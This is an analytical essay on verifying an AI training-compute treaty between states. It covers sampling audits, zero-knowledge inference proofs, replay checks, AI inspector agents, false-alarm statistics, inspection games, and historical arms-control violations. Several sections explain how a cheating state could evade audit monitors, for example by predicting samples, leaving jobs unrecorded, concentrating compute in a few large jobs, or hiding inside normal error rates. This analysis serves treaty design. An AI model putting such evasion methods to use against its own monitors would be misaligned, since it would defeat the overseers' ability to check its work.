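Zero-knowledge proofs are among the checks that need the most computation, so they are a useful test case. Cankaya imagines a fleet of 200,000 chips that answers 17 billion requests a day. zkLLM takes 803 seconds to produce a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters, so one chip can produce about 108 proofs a day. If the operator sets aside 100 chips, or 0.05 per cent of the fleet, those chips can prove about 11,000 requests a day, roughly one in 1.6 million.

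If all of a day's proofs succeed, the verifier can be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.028 per cent of the requests broke the rules. This means that if the share had been any higher, the audit would have found a violation at least 95 per cent of the time.

But 0.028 per cent of 17 billion is still about 4.8 million requests a day. This is tiny relative to the training cap. If all requests are about the same size, these take up the working time of 56 chips, which would need about 140 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP at the speed of an H100. The number looks much more serious if the treaty also bans certain uses of permitted models, such as help with biological weapons. Cankaya regards secret use of an approved model for a banned purpose as the hardest violation to detect, and 4.8 million requests could give a weapons programme a great deal of help.

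The state couldn't count on that allowance every day, because the verifier draws a new sample each time. Every forbidden request carries a risk of exposure of about one in 1.6 million. The chance of exposure reaches 50 per cent after about 1.1 million forbidden requests and 95 per cent after about 4.8 million, whether the state makes them in a day or over a year. The allowance is therefore closer to a lifetime total than to a daily quota. It would worry the verifier most if a state could get everything it wanted from a single short burst of requests.

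Cankaya assumes that a model 100 times larger takes ten times as much computation to prove, because the computation zkLLM needed grew roughly with the square root of model size. Proving the same 0.028 per cent would then take 1,000 chips, or 0.5 per cent of the fleet. That assumption may be too optimistic. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) gives zkLLM's time for a 7-billion-parameter model as 388 seconds, less than half the time for 13 billion. This looks more like proportional growth, although the two measurements may come from different hardware. If computation grows in proportion to model size, the larger model would need 10,000 proving chips, or 5 per cent of the fleet. Cankaya wants the whole verification system to cost less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent.

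Estimates based on zkLLM are also going out of date. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports that a public version of zkLLM took about 1.9 times as long as the published figure, on a somewhat different card and configuration. But *Sable* (2026) describes a system that is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM per parameter and token, partly because it ran on a faster chip. Its proofs are not yet zero-knowledge, so they might reveal something about the model.

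A system called FlashProve does include zero knowledge. *Sable* puts its proving time at 0.56 trillionths of a second per token for each active parameter (one the model uses for that token), compared with about 30 trillionths for zkLLM. At FlashProve's rate, the proof in Cankaya's example would take 15 seconds instead of 803, and the same 100 chips could rule out a violating share above about 0.0005 per cent, or 88,000 requests a day. A model with a trillion active parameters would need about 19 minutes per proof, not much longer than zkLLM needed for 13 billion. These are extrapolations, and FlashProve's figure comes from inputs of 1,024 tokens. Longer inputs would take more time per token, because the model relates each token to all the earlier ones.

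Some researchers reduce the work further by proving only part of each computation. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), the operator first commits to the whole computation and then proves a random selection of the model's layers. The tests go up to a model with 70 billion parameters, but most of the timings come from a single run. The method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* opens a small random part of the computation and takes milliseconds instead of minutes. However, each proof contains some of the model's weights, so rival states would be unlikely to agree to it unless the proofs stayed inside an isolated audit room.

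All of these systems prove inference, whereas the example treaty caps training. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) observe that rules based on training compute currently depend on companies' own reports, because no technical method exists to verify a training run. They propose combining a training plan that the developer fixes in advance, commitments to intermediate results, and a record of the traffic between machines. Until someone demonstrates such a system on a large run, zero-knowledge proofs, like replay, can support the cap only indirectly.

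### When the sampling formula fails

The formula assumes that the state can't predict which jobs the verifier will pick. Munich's ticket inspections suggest what can happen when people see a check coming. In 1997 the city treasurer complained that the inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. The fare and the fine were roughly in line with Avenhaus's model, in which the fines should have covered that cost. One of Avenhaus's explanations is that habitual fare dodgers recognised the inspectors before they could check anyone.

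An operator that knew the sample in advance could likewise run forbidden jobs outside it, so it must commit to its records before anyone draws the sample. The operator might also fear that the verifier will pick jobs for their intelligence value. A coin-flip protocol can satisfy both sides. Each side commits to a secret number, then both reveal their numbers, and a formula combines them into the selection, which is random as long as at least one side chose its number randomly. Cankaya and colleagues use such protocols where their network equipment needs random numbers.

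The formula also assumes that a check on a forbidden job always exposes it. If a check exposes the job only with probability d, the chance of detection falls to 1 − (1 − d × f)^n, and the verifier needs about 1/d times as many checks. This matters most for banned uses, because a zero-knowledge proof can show that an approved model produced an answer, but not that the answer was harmless. A person, or more likely another AI system, has to read the exchange and judge it. If that judge recognises 60 per cent of forbidden requests, a day with no detections in the example rules out only a forbidden share above 0.046 per cent, or about 8 million requests. Proving only a few of a model's layers is similarly weak against a state that alters a single layer, but much less so against one that runs a different model, since almost every layer would then be wrong.

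Third, the records must be complete. A job that leaves no commitment can't be selected, so its p is zero however many checks are made. The same is true of all work in a data centre unknown to the verifier. A figure such as 0.028 per cent applies only to recorded work.

Finally, the harm has to grow with the share of violating jobs. If jobs differ greatly in size, a state can fit a lot of computation into very few of them. Suppose it split a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP into about 250,000 jobs, each a million times larger than the average request in Cankaya's example. Sampling one job in 1.6 million would have only about a 14 per cent chance of catching any of them. The verifier can correct this by sampling jobs with probability proportional to the computation they use. If the hidden run occupied 10,000 of the 200,000 chips, each check would have a 5 per cent chance of landing on it, and about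 60 checks would find it with 95 per cent probability. Avenhaus reports a similar result from arms control, that inspectors should put more effort where cheating is most profitable, because cheating will concentrate there.

Another option is to limit something more closely tied to the harm than the number of bad requests. For example, *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* limits the unexplained data leaving the machines. A limit in bits suits the training cap because a trained model is a large file.

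How much harm a small violation does depends partly on strategy. SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, connects American verification standards in the 1960s and 1970s with the belief that marginal changes hardly matter when both sides have large arsenals. Later standards reflected a belief that even marginal superiority was worth having. If a small lead in AI helps a state build a larger one, the second view may fit AI better, and negotiators would need to aim for a smaller undetected share than the computing totals suggest.

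Sampling offers almost no protection against harm that a single request can cause. If one answer contained the missing step in a weapon design, the verifier in the example would have about a 1 in 1.6 million chance of selecting it. A treaty meant to stop such requests would have to rely on safeguards in the model or on strict control over who may use it.

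## What if an alarm may be an accident?

The deterrence condition assumes that an honest state never sets off an alarm, but real equipment raises false alarms. Suppose Chinese auditors replay a chatbot request from an American data centre and get a different answer from the one on record. The operator may have run a secret model, but a cosmic ray may also have flipped a bit in the chip's memory, or a technician may have forgotten to log a setting. If the alarm came from software that looks for forbidden uses, it may have misclassified a harmless request. Attribution means finding out which of these happened and who was responsible.

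Cankaya warns that the threat of exposure deters a state much less if it knows it can pass off an anomaly as a malfunction, and that an agreement soon collapses if the verifier treats every bug as a deliberate violation. He wants engineers to test the system until both sides know its typical false alarms and their causes. He also wants the parties to agree on an investigation procedure that reliably ends in a finding of either error or malice. He leaves the details of that procedure open because he considers them partly a political question.

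### Hiding among the errors

Some commenters on Cankaya's overview thought this gap weakened his argument that a single detection defeats a state that wants to stay hidden. One objected that the argument holds only if an alarm means cheating. This commenter mainly worried about the inspector agents, AI systems that would read sampled records in the audit room and judge whether the recorded use was allowed. A state would not have to evade them, because it could keep its violations within the normal error rate until the verifier learned to ignore alarms.

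In the earlier example, the verifier checks 11,000 of 17 billion requests a day. Suppose an inspector agent wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless requests and recognises 60 per cent of forbidden ones. An honest data centre then produces about 11 flags a day. If 0.028 per cent of requests are forbidden, or 4.8 million a day, the sample contains about three of them and the agent flags about two, which raises the daily total to about 13. Over a few months the verifier could be sure that the increase was real, but the state could blame it on a software update or a change in what customers ask.

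Cankaya's replies to this commenter address a different complaint, that exact replay would be impractical across a whole fleet. He pointed to his tests of exact inference replay and added that developers want identical results anyway, because they make training more stable. The commenter accepted the point for inference but not for training, where each step depends on the ones before it, so auditors would need a lot of compute to rerun a random sample. Cankaya would start with inference and rely on audits of finished models until methods for verifying training are ready. The commenter expected those audits to give the most ambiguous evidence, and complained that Cankaya still hadn't answered the point about false alarms.

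The overview lists a low false-alarm rate for inspector agents as an open research question, so the critics seem right on that point. Their objection is much weaker against checks that don't involve judgement.

### Mismatches and judgements

Baker and colleagues identify six reasons why an honest replay might fail. For example, chatbots use random numbers to vary their answers, and some models send a request to different internal components depending on which other requests they are handling. The operator can deal with five of these by fixing or recording the conditions. The sixth, hardware error, is rare. Baker and colleagues cite two studies that found up to about one and about thirty random memory errors per billion hours of a device's operation.

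At the higher of those rates, 200,000 devices would have about 50 errors a year. Auditors who sample one request in 1.6 million would probably never see one of these errors, although a defective chip could produce many more. If a state used an undeclared model for 0.1 per cent of requests, about 11 of each day's 11,000 replays would fail, which is more than random memory errors could explain.

Repeating a failed replay shows whether the auditors' own machines were at fault. It can't show whether an error in the original run was accidental, because a correct replay will disagree with a wrong record every time. The parties therefore need to agree on an allowance for such errors. Another of Cankaya's commenters feared that a prover with a say in this allowance could exploit it. An allowance based on measured error rates will be small enough to leave little to exploit.

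Judgements are harder to settle, because even experts who read a whole conversation about a virus may disagree on whether it served vaccine research or a weapons programme. Existing tools allow for this uncertainty. Cankaya mentions Clio, Anthropic's system for finding patterns in how people use Claude, whose results by design do not trigger automatic enforcement. He also describes Agentic Witnessing, a protocol in which an AI auditor reads private files and may answer "unsure".

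| Result of a check | Possible innocent causes | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic is missing or doesn't match its hash | Storage failure, faulty tap | An accusation of breaking the record-keeping rules |
| Repeated replays give a different answer from the record | Hardware error in the original run, unrecorded setting | An accusation of false reporting, if such cases exceed the allowance |
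| Power use is too high for the declared work | Meter error, inefficient software | A closer inspection of the cluster |
| An inspector agent flags a forbidden use | Misreading of a harmless request | Review by people from both sides |

Even the first two results prove only that a record is wrong, which may be an honest mistake. A treaty can avoid most arguments about intent by making accurate record-keeping a duty in itself, so that the operator is responsible for a missing record whatever the reason. Negotiators can also replace some judgements with exact checks. Cankaya points out that approving a new model takes judgement, but checking whether a running model is on the approved list does not. The two governments can then argue about the model before anyone uses it, when neither is accusing the other of a violation.

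### What false alarms do to deterrence

Let a be the probability that an honest state sets off an alarm, and suppose that the verifier punishes every alarm in the same way. G and L are the gain and loss as before, and p is the probability that a cheating state sets off an alarm. Cheating is still worth (1 − p) × G − p × L on average. Complying used to be worth zero, but now it costs a × L. Cheating therefore doesn't pay when:

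(p − a) × L ≥ (1 − p) × G

Solving for p gives p ≥ (G + a × L) / (G + L). If G and L are both 10, increasing a from 0 to 20 per cent raises the required p from 50 to 60 per cent.

Despite this increase, the instruments still have to catch only half of the violations, because faults also set off alarms when a state is cheating. If a fault sets off an alarm 20 per cent of the time, and the violation itself sets one off in half of the remaining cases, then p is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60 per cent.

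False alarms do more damage by changing how governments behave. An honest state in this example loses 2 on average. If the penalty were 90, the state would lose 18 on average, more than the 10 it could gain by cheating, and it might refuse to sign the treaty. A verifier with weak instruments can therefore rely on heavy penalties only if false alarms are rare.

The verifier may also stop acting on alarms. If p is 90 per cent, a is 20 per cent, and G and L are both 10, it has to punish at least five in eight alarms to keep cheating unprofitable. A state that can get half of them excused has reason to cheat. This supports the commenters' objection, although the state first has to persuade the verifier.

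One remedy is to make false alarms less harmful to honest states. If an investigation usually clears an honest state, so that it loses 2 instead of 10 from an alarm, the required p falls from 60 to 52 per cent.

### How much does one alarm prove?

Suppose that, before any alarm, the verifier thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that its rival is cheating in a given year. The system detects 90 per cent of violations, and an honest state has a 20 per cent chance of setting off an alarm during the year. In 1,000 such years, the rival cheats in 50 and sets off an alarm in 45 of them. It complies in the other 950 and sets off an alarm in 190 of them. Only 45 of the 235 alarms come from cheating, so when an alarm occurs, there is about a 19 per cent chance that the rival is cheating.

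If the false-alarm probability were 1 per cent, there would be about ten false alarms instead of 190, and about 83 per cent of alarms would come from real violations. Better detection would hardly help, since even a system that caught every violation would raise that share only from 19 to 21 per cent.

Successful deterrence makes the problem worse, because when states cheat less often, a larger share of alarms are accidents. If the verifier initially puts the chance of cheating at 1 per cent instead of 5, the chance that an alarm is due to cheating is only 4 per cent with the poorer system and 48 per cent with the better one.

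A false-alarm probability of 1 per cent a year is also a very strict standard for a system that makes 11,000 checks a day. That is about four million checks a year, so no more than about one check in 400 million can go wrong. An inspector agent that errs once in 1,000 checks falls far short of this. Replay might meet the standard, but only if the operator records the settings without mistakes.

Several alarms together can be persuasive. With the poorer system, a second independent alarm raises the 19 per cent to about 52, and a third raises it to 83, as high as one alarm from the better system. But the alarms must have separate causes, because a broken meter that goes off three months in a row gives the verifier little more evidence than a single alarm.

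### Setting the threshold against an opponent

Someone has to decide how large an anomaly must be before it counts as an alarm. Statisticians treat this as a hypothesis test, in which a lower threshold catches more violations but also raises more false alarms. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) extends such tests to a contest between two players. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) distinguishes this contest from quality control, where faults occur at random and nobody tries to hide them. A state that cheats will choose the violation the test is least likely to detect.

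*Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) shows how an inspector can allow for this. The inspector announces a test, and the state then decides whether to comply and, if not, how to spread its violation over time. For each false-alarm rate, the inspector finds the test that works best against the best-hidden violation. The inspector then picks the false-alarm rate at which the state just stops gaining from cheating, and the state complies. If a false alarm harms an honest state as much as being caught harms a cheater, the equation for that rate is the inequality above with an equals sign. Avenhaus and Okada assume that a false alarm does less harm.

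Engineers can find the best test with technical knowledge alone. Choosing the false-alarm rate is a political decision, because it depends on the state's gains and losses, and Avenhaus and Okada warn that often nobody can estimate even their ranges.

The choice can be hard with power readings. If Lucid Computing's target of 10 per cent accuracy is treated as the standard error, the error on a cluster of 100,000 chips equals the power use of 10,000 chips. With G and L both at 10, a verifier who wants to deter a hidden run on 20,000 chips should sound the alarm when power use exceeds what the declared work would need by about 19,700 chips' worth. About 2.5 per cent of honest readings would set off this alarm. To deter a run on 10,000 chips, the threshold has to fall to about 6,900 chips' worth, and 25 per cent of honest readings would set off the alarm, ten times as many as before.

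Averaging four readings would halve the random error and bring the rate back to 2.5 per cent, but it would not correct a meter that always reads too high.

The state may also respond to the threshold. *Reasonable Doubt and Beyond* (Liu, 2018) models an inspector who must reach a verdict on evidence that the suspect has tried to conceal. In this model, an inspector who cares more about convicting the guilty can end up acquitting more people, both guilty and innocent. A verifier therefore can't judge a threshold only by how it would have performed on past data.

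### Why commit in advance?

As in Avenhaus's model, an inspector who announces a policy in advance can deter cheating without extra visits. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) studies an inspector with fewer visits than periods to cover. In an example with two periods, one visit and a state that wants to violate once, the penalty equals the gain, and a detected violation is half as bad for the inspector as a successful one.

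The inspector's best plan is to visit in the first period with a probability of one third. If the inspector can still change this plan, the state violates in the first period with a probability of two thirds. The state can't just comply, because an inspector who expected compliance would save the visit for later, and the state would then want to violate. If the inspector commits to the plan, the state complies as long as a visit remains. This halves the inspector's expected loss, from two thirds of the harm of a successful violation to one third. The remaining loss arises when the inspector uses the visit in the first period and the state violates in the second, so a treaty should never let a state know that inspections have run out.

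Von Stengel's model has no false alarms, but a verifier faces a similar temptation after an alarm. If it decides how to respond case by case, the state can expect a chance to argue each time. Both sides have a reason to settle the rules beforehand, because both want to avoid false alarms, as Avenhaus and Canty (1996) observe in *Inspector Leadership*.

Commitment also has drawbacks, which *Commitment versus Flexibility* weighs against the benefits in its study of law enforcement. A verifier committed to punishing a state after every alarm would sometimes have to punish what it believed was an accident. It would do better to commit to investigating every alarm and punishing only if the investigation confirms a violation.

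### From an alarm to an accusation

When a finding is ambiguous, Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier first ask for an explanation, preferably through a permanent commission of experts, as arms control studies have recommended. If the explanation is unconvincing, the verifier would concentrate its checks on the suspect site, perhaps by sampling far more of the site's work. The IAEA commonly responds to ambiguous findings by repeating a facility's entire inventory, which is slow and costly. The prospect of such an investigation also encourages operators to keep careful records.

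If doubts remain, the verifier can ask to see more. The audit room might release more than a yes or no, or more people might read the operator's records, beginning with the operator's own staff. These steps put secrets at risk, since a few kilobytes could reveal an algorithm. In an extreme case, the verifier could demand that the operator switch off the suspect cluster during the investigation. At the $2 an hour that Baker and colleagues assume for an H100, a week's pause on 100,000 chips would cost about $34 million, or about 1 per cent of the chips' purchase price.

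An investigation can make an accusation much more reliable. Suppose it confirms 80 per cent of real violations and clears 95 per cent of false alarms. Of the 235 alarms in the example, about 45 remain, and 36 of those come from cheating, so the probability that an alarm reflects cheating rises from 19 to 79 per cent. The chance that an honest state faces an accusation in a given year falls from 20 per cent to 1 per cent. The investigation also clears some cheaters, which lowers the overall detection probability from 90 to 72 per cent. This is still above the 51 per cent that the verifier needs when gain and loss are equal, but it would not deter a breakout worth far more than the penalty.

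A state might still try to build up a large violation from many small ones, keeping the evidence just short of proof. To deter this, Baker and colleagues suggest imposing part of a penalty, or imposing it with some probability, when the evidence is suggestive but inconclusive. An honest state with faulty equipment would sometimes be penalized too, though it could reduce its penalties by repairing the equipment.

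Old records may also help to settle a dispute. Cankaya wants auditors to be able to recheck them with newer software, so that a cheater has to worry about detection methods that do not exist yet. Baker and colleagues estimate that keeping the data adds on the order of 0.01 per cent to the cost of inference, but they also suggest deleting records after perhaps a few days to protect privacy, especially if auditors have found no discrepancies. The parties could compromise by keeping flagged records for years and deleting the rest, but auditors could not then use later methods to recheck the records that earlier software had passed.

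### Vela and Iraq

On September 22, 1979, an American Vela satellite recorded a double flash of light over the ocean between South Africa and Antarctica. Nuclear explosions in the atmosphere produce such a flash, and the Vela satellites had detected dozens of earlier tests this way. This time the satellite's two light sensors disagreed more than usual, and American aircraft found no radioactive debris. A White House panel of scientists concluded in 1980 that the signal was probably not from a nuclear explosion, and suggested that a small meteoroid had hit the satellite. The Naval Research Laboratory, which had studied underwater sound recordings, thought it was a test. Many experts now suspect Israel, possibly with South African help, but neither country has admitted it.

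The satellites' good record made a false alarm unlikely, but the details of this signal made it harder to trust. Even if the US government had been certain that there was an explosion, it would still have had to work out who caused it. It also had a diplomatic reason to prefer the innocent explanation, because an Israeli test would have forced it to confront an ally. A verifier that wanted to preserve an AI agreement would also be tempted to treat an alarm as an accident.

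The United States made the opposite mistake in Iraq, which Cankaya cites as a warning against escalating over ambiguous technical evidence. In 2002 American intelligence agencies disagreed about thousands of aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. The CIA believed they were for centrifuges to enrich uranium, while specialists at the Department of Energy thought they were for artillery rockets. IAEA inspectors returned to Iraq that November. By March 2003 they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme, judged that the tubes were probably for rockets, and asked for a few more months. The United States and its allies invaded within two weeks. An American-led survey later found neither stockpiles of banned weapons nor a revived nuclear programme.

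The inspectors had been following a procedure much like the one Baker and colleagues describe, with questions, site visits and technical analysis. They were getting closer to the right answer, but the United States was not willing to wait for the result.

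## Has the risk of detection deterred states before?

The United States invaded Iraq over weapons that Iraq did not have, but governments have more often found real violations and done little about them. The deterrence condition assumes that a loss L follows whenever the verifier catches a cheater, but somebody has to impose that loss, and doing so usually harms them too.

### After detection

In January 1961, diplomats were trying to agree on a ban on nuclear tests, and most of the debate was about how to detect a secret one. The American strategist Fred Iklé, who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued in his *Foreign Affairs* article "After Detection—What?" that even a very high chance of detection will not deter a state that thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction". His 1960 study for RAND, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, had already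 examined what might happen after a violation was detected.

Iklé expected little from world opinion, because people forget quickly. He thought that political and economic sanctions would probably fail without military measures to back them, and that the injured government might prefer to overlook a violation in order to protect other policies. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, describes Iklé's distinction between two kinds of military response. Restorative measures, such as resuming its own tests, return the injured state to where it would have been without the agreement. Punitive measures, such as a lasting military build-up, leave the violator worse off than before. Restoration is a weak deterrent because the worst a cheater can expect is to gain nothing. Punishment deters better, but it requires the injured state to spend more on defence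 and accept a more dangerous rivalry.

If the response is only restorative, L is whatever the cheater loses when the agreement ends. A state that never valued the agreement loses nothing, so L is zero and the condition p ≥ G / (G + L) holds only if detection is certain.

The formula can also include doubt about the response. Let c be the probability that the verifier punishes a violation it has proved, and suppose that the cheater keeps its whole gain if the verifier does nothing. Cheating does not pay when:

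p × c ≥ G / (G + L)

When G and L are both 10, the right-hand side is 50 per cent. If c is 60 per cent, the verifier has to detect 83 per cent of violations. If c is below 50 per cent, even detecting every violation is not enough.

### A radar too big to hide

In July 1983, an American satellite photographed a radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. One of its two main buildings was 270 feet tall. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 prohibited the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their whole territory against missiles. It allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outward, because a radar deep inside could help guide interceptors. The Krasnoyarsk radar was more than 700 kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east across Soviet territory.

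Soviet planners do not seem to have counted on hiding the radar. *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018) cites Russian commentators who say the government expected the Americans to find it quickly and accept it as a minor technical violation. In the notation above, the government put p close to one and c close to zero.

The gain may also have been small. The Soviet Union may have broken one of its most important treaties to cut construction costs. Former Soviet officials say that the legal site, at Norilsk in the far north, stood on permafrost, where building would have been difficult and expensive. *The Glasnost tours* (Hoffman, 2010) reports that a secret CIA report of 1986 also concluded that the Soviet Union had chosen the site it used to save money, and that the radar filled a gap in early warning. Some Pentagon officials suspected that the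 radar was part of a plan for a nationwide missile defence.

The planners misjudged how quickly the Americans would find the radar. Analysts put the start of construction in 1981 or 1982, so the United States took a year or more to notice one of the largest buildings in Siberia, probably because it had little reason to search that region. The planners were nearly right about the punishment. Koch and colleagues found no American response specific to the radar and no evidence that officials considered economic sanctions. In March 1987, President Reagan called compliance "an essential prerequisite" for future agreements, but nine months later he signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty while the radar was still standing.

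The United States kept demanding, for about six years and at the highest level, that the Soviet Union dismantle the radar. Moscow first claimed the radar was for tracking satellites, although a Communist Party official admitted the violation in an internal note in December 1986. The Soviet government then offered to stop construction if the Americans stopped work on radars in Greenland and Britain, and later to turn the site into an international space centre. Washington refused both offers. In September 1989, Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to dismantle the radar without conditions. Koch and colleagues give most of the credit to the steady pressure, but think the Soviet Union might have held out longer under a leader less interested in good relations with the West.

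### Violations that inspectors had no right to see

The Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union signed in 1972, banned the development and production of biological weapons. Britain's draft had included on-site verification, but the United States and the Soviet Union removed it while negotiating the final text, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* from CISSM, a security studies centre at the University of Maryland. At the end of 1971, a few months before the signing, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that nearly 50 institutes and factories worked on the programme under civilian cover, alongside five military facilities.

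An anthrax outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk killed at least 68 people in 1979. American officials suspected a weapons accident, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the two governments argued about it throughout the 1980s. The West learned the full scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only from people who had worked in it. The first important defector, the institute director Vladimir Pasechnik, reached Britain in October 1989.

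The programme continued even then. The United States and Britain protested in May 1990, and Soviet officials drafted a false reply. When Ken Alibek, a senior manager of the programme, brought the draft to the Foreign Ministry, a deputy minister told him that "none of what is written here is true", according to a University of Maryland presentation (2013). Washington and London kept the dispute quiet, apparently because they did not want to weaken Gorbachev while negotiating with him about Germany and nuclear arms. Iklé had expected injured governments to behave this way. Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992 and ordered an end to the programme but, as *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes, Russian officials under Vladimir Putin have denied that it was offensive. Outsiders have never been able to confirm that the programme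 stopped.

Russia's later violation of the INF Treaty also took place without inspections, which had ended in 2001. The treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. American intelligence agencies believe that Russia was developing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, by the mid-2000s. The United States raised the matter privately in 2013, accused Russia publicly in 2014, and left the treaty in 2019, while Russia denied the charge throughout. Russia suffered little apart from sanctions on two companies and the loss of a treaty its leaders had complained about for years. The American withdrawal was a restorative measure that freed both countries from the ban.

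Inspectors visited Iraq and Syria only to check nuclear material that the two governments had declared. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq started a secret programme to enrich uranium. IAEA inspectors went to the Tuwaitha complex near Baghdad about twice a year and found the declared reactor fuel in order, while Iraqi scientists did undeclared work in other buildings on the site. The programme became known in 1991, after Iraq had lost the Gulf War, when the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers and a defector described the enrichment equipment.

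Syria built a reactor in the desert near Deir ez-Zor with North Korean help, while the IAEA checked a small research reactor near Damascus. In 2007 Israeli intelligence obtained photographs taken inside the desert reactor, and Israeli aircraft destroyed the building that September. In 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building had very likely been a reactor and reported Syria to the Security Council, which took no action.

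### A false declaration

In North Korea, inspectors found the decisive evidence themselves. In May 1992, the government declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion in 1990. The IAEA took samples from the equipment and waste, and within months laboratory analysis showed that North Korea had separated plutonium several times. American satellite images showed two sites where it seemed to be hiding waste. When the IAEA demanded access to the sites in February 1993, North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

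The inspectors had caught North Korea, but responding was harder. The United States pressed for sanctions and considered bombing the reactor. But North Korean artillery could reach Seoul, and a war might have killed enormous numbers of people. The two governments made a deal in October 1994. North Korea would freeze its plutonium programme, and the United States would arrange for it to receive two power reactors and 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year. Roberts notes that the American negotiator, Robert Gallucci, credited sanctions with an important part in moving North Korea to an agreement. Even so, North Korea ended up with a better offer than it had before it was caught, and it tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

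| Violation | What the treaty's monitors watched | How long it lasted | Who found it, and how | What the violator paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | Nothing on site | 1975 to at least 1992 | Western governments, mainly from defectors after 1989 | Quiet protests, then talks about access |
| Iraq's uranium enrichment | Declared nuclear material | About 1982 to 1991 | Inspectors with new powers after the Gulf War, helped by a defector | Nothing before the war over Kuwait; afterwards the loss of the programme and 12 years of sanctions |
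| North Korea's undeclared plutonium | Declared nuclear sites, from May 1992 | Separation from about 1989; the false declaration lasted months | IAEA laboratory analysis and American satellites | Threats of sanctions and attack, followed by an offer of reactors and fuel |
| Krasnoyarsk radar | Whatever satellites could see | 1981 or 1982 to 1989 | An American satellite in 1983 | Six years of diplomatic pressure and the loss of the radar |
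| Syria's reactor | A research reactor elsewhere | About 2001 to 2007 | Israeli intelligence | The reactor, destroyed from the air |
| Russia's 9M729 missile | Nothing on site after 2001 | About 2008 to 2019 | American intelligence | Sanctions on two companies and the end of the treaty |

Routine treaty inspections exposed only one of the six violations, but this is weak evidence against inspection because inspectors had no access to the relevant sites in the other five cases. Under the training cap, a false report about declared chips would resemble the North Korean case, and a hidden data centre would resemble the Syrian one.

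The last column is more worrying for an agreement between the United States and China. Only Iraq and Syria suffered heavy penalties, and both were much weaker than the countries that attacked them. The Soviet Union and Russia had large nuclear arsenals, and North Korea could threaten Seoul. Each of them lost little beyond the money it had spent on what it built. A rival that could retaliate against the United States or China would have good reason to expect similarly light penalties.

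Punishing a state also requires allies' help, or at least their tolerance. Koch and colleagues found that governments enforce two-party agreements more easily than larger ones. America's allies had doubts about how serious the Krasnoyarsk radar was, but they had no say under the ABM Treaty. A training cap between two countries would have the same advantage if either could respond alone. But cutting a cheater off from chips and chipmaking machines would require help from Taiwan, the Netherlands and others, who might not feel threatened by the violation. Roberts observed the same problem in the 1990s, when Middle Eastern governments took little interest in North Korea's cheating and East Asian governments took little interest in Iraq's.

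Those governments would also have to believe the evidence. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. It failed to convince many friendly governments, and Roberts thinks this damaged later American accusations too. Evidence from an AI audit room could face worse doubts, because the designs discussed earlier let very little information out of the room to protect secrets.

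### Agreements that held

The INF Treaty worked well while inspections lasted. By mid-1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles under each other's supervision. Each also kept inspectors permanently outside one of the other's missile factories. The SS-25, a Soviet missile that the treaty allowed, looked the same from outside as the banned SS-20. Inspectors told them apart with a detector that measured the neutrons from their warheads, as *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes. The most serious dispute was over SS-23 missiles that Moscow had given to its East European allies without telling the Americans. But nobody has shown that either side kept a secret force of banned missiles.

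New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and allowed each country 18 inspections a year. The Obama administration repeatedly certified that Russia was complying, although the two governments had some unresolved questions about implementation. The inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia refused to resume them in 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, but promised to keep to the limits. The treaty expired in February 2026.

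Russia did all this in the open. North Korea also chose an open break in 1993, when inspectors got too close. The other side still has to decide how to respond, so c matters as much for open violations as for secret ones.

### Missing cases

Koch and colleagues conclude from four cases (Germany under the Treaty of Versailles, the Krasnoyarsk radar, Iraq after 1991, and North Korea) that deterring a determined violator is difficult and perhaps nearly impossible. They acknowledge that the sample may be skewed because every case is a violation. This is a serious weakness, because they chose only cases in which deterrence had already failed. The six cases in the table have the same weakness.

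The record also leaves out undiscovered violations and those that states considered but decided not to attempt. Suppose ten states want to cheat, inspections deter eight of them, and inspectors catch one of the two that go ahead. Now suppose only one of the ten wants to cheat, and inspectors catch it. In both cases, historians would see one violator and nine states that seem to have complied, even though inspections prevented eight violations in the first case and none in the second.

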